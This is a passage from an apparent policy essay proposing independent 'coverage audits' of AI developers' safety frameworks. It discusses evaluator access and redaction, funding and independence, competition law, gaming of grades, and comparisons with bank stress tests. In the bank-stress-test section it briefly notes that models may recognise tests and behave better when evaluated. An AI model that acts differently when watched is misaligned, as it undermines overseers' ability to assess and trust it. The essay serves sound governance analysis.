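Most of a coverage audit needs only public documents. Confidential evidence matters in the scenario interviews and when a company says an unpublished practice fills a gap. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary. Jurkovic and colleagues saw the company's internal Risk Report but little else, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

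In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR had far more access than in the earlier review. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

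That is much better than a veto, but readers still can't check most of the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A coverage auditor should refuse a veto, accept only redactions that it can describe, and publish two grades where they differ, one based on public documents and one on everything it saw. If a company gets Full only on confidential evidence, it hasn't made a promise that outsiders can hold it to.

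Holding developers' secrets also makes an auditor a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that thieves had stolen one of its keys to public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure. It believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation holding the secrets of 18 developers would attract more determined attackers, so it should read what it can on the companies' own premises and take away as little as possible.

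### Paying for the audit

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, a sensible rule that Anthropic does not yet fully meet. A month earlier, it had announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

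Anthropic argues in its defence that embedded evaluation is new and that nobody has settled how to fund it or what evaluators should be allowed to see. Some company has to try it first, and Anthropic has been candid about the problem, but Accenture would still have a good commercial reason not to upset an important client. The wider field has similar problems. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of the tests and the evaluators' independence.

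A coverage audit can avoid most of this because it is much cheaper. A foundation could pay for the coding, and even a full round of scenarios would cost a tiny fraction of what embedded evaluation costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so large sums are available for this kind of work.

Independence also depends on things other than fees. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to come back next year has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third in SaferAI's own ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it would have been better for someone else to score G42. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Neither case shows that a result was wrong. In a coverage audit, nobody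 who has advised a developer should grade it, and the auditor should not give companies credit for agreeing with its own campaigns.

### What competitors can share

Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements between rivals and some exchanges of information. Developers can usually discuss test methods or the lessons of an accident without much difficulty, but discussing prices, customers or release dates is far riskier. The hardest case is an agreement among several developers not to release a kind of model until all of them have certain safeguards, because it may improve safety and still look like an agreement to limit supply.

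Unlike grading public frameworks, scenario interviews raise these problems, which is one reason to hold them separately and have a competition lawyer read the questions first. The auditor must also avoid accidentally passing commercial secrets between companies. Suppose it reports that three developers spend an average of $400 million a year on security. If two of them spend $300 million and $500 million and share their figures with each other, they can work out that the third spends $400 million. With so few companies, reporting a broad range is safer than reporting an average.

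These precautions limit what a private auditor can do. It can report that two developers have no agreed way to warn each other, but probably shouldn't negotiate the agreement for them. A regulator with a legal mandate to conduct the audit would have more freedom, and the companies would have less reason to worry about taking part.

### Developers who write for the score

An auditor's published grades give companies a reason to improve the wording of their frameworks, but not necessarily anything else. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of reputation. They give xAI as an example of a company whose conduct did not match its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which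 Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests. The final version omitted those thresholds, so someone who read only that version would not know they had existed, though this does not prove why xAI removed them.

A coverage audit is easy to exploit in the same way. A company could try to improve its grade by writing that it will "apply appropriate safeguards" to any model that poses a severe risk of military escalation. The coders should give Full only if an outsider could tell when a model had reached the threshold. They can also ask for evidence that the company uses the threshold, such as the date of the last test and the safeguard that would follow. Checking every claim would take too long, so they can check a random sample. If one in five of a company's claims is empty and the coders check ten, the chance of finding at least one empty claim is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

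The auditor should publish its grading rules in advance, so that companies know what it expects, but keep the scenarios secret until the interviews. It should also treat openly explained omissions fairly. Otherwise the audit would penalize developers for narrow frameworks, even when they had good reasons for them, and reward padding.

### The comparison with bank stress tests

In 2009, American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banks against the same hypothetical recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Using one scenario made the results comparable, and publishing them for each bank showed where the weaknesses were. A coverage audit can likewise test every AI developer's safety framework against the same scenario and publish the results for each developer.

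Regulators also check how banks' plans affect one another. Suppose a bank plans to survive a crisis by selling $5 billion of bonds, which would lower their price by 1%. The plan works if only one bank uses it. If ten banks do, they will try to sell $50 billion at once, the price may fall by 10%, and each bank will raise less than it needs. In a system-wide exercise run by the Bank of England in 2023 and 2024, about 50 financial firms explained how they would respond to a market shock, and then how they would respond to the effects of one another's actions.

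AI developers could have the same problem. Suppose three of them each serve 100 million people, and each plans to send its customers to the same rival if it has to withdraw a dangerous model overnight. Each plan looks sound on its own because the rival has room for 120 million more people. But if a shared weakness forced all three to withdraw their models on the same day, 180 million people would have no replacement, perhaps including some who run hospitals and power stations.

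The comparison fails in several places. Bank regulators can add up losses in money and draw on long records of recessions and defaults, while AI risks have neither a common scale nor a comparable record. Regulators can also order a bank to hand over data or raise capital, whereas a private auditor must rely on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily.

AI models also differ from the mortgages that bank regulators examine, because a model might behave better when it is being tested. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Regulators can also close a failing bank, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

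Bank regulators have left gaps despite their advantages. The US Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after interest rates had risen sharply and reduced the value of its bonds. The scenario had left out this danger, and the bank was not yet among those that the Federal Reserve tested. To make similar omissions less likely, a coverage auditor should invite outsiders to propose missing risks and developers before each round, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.
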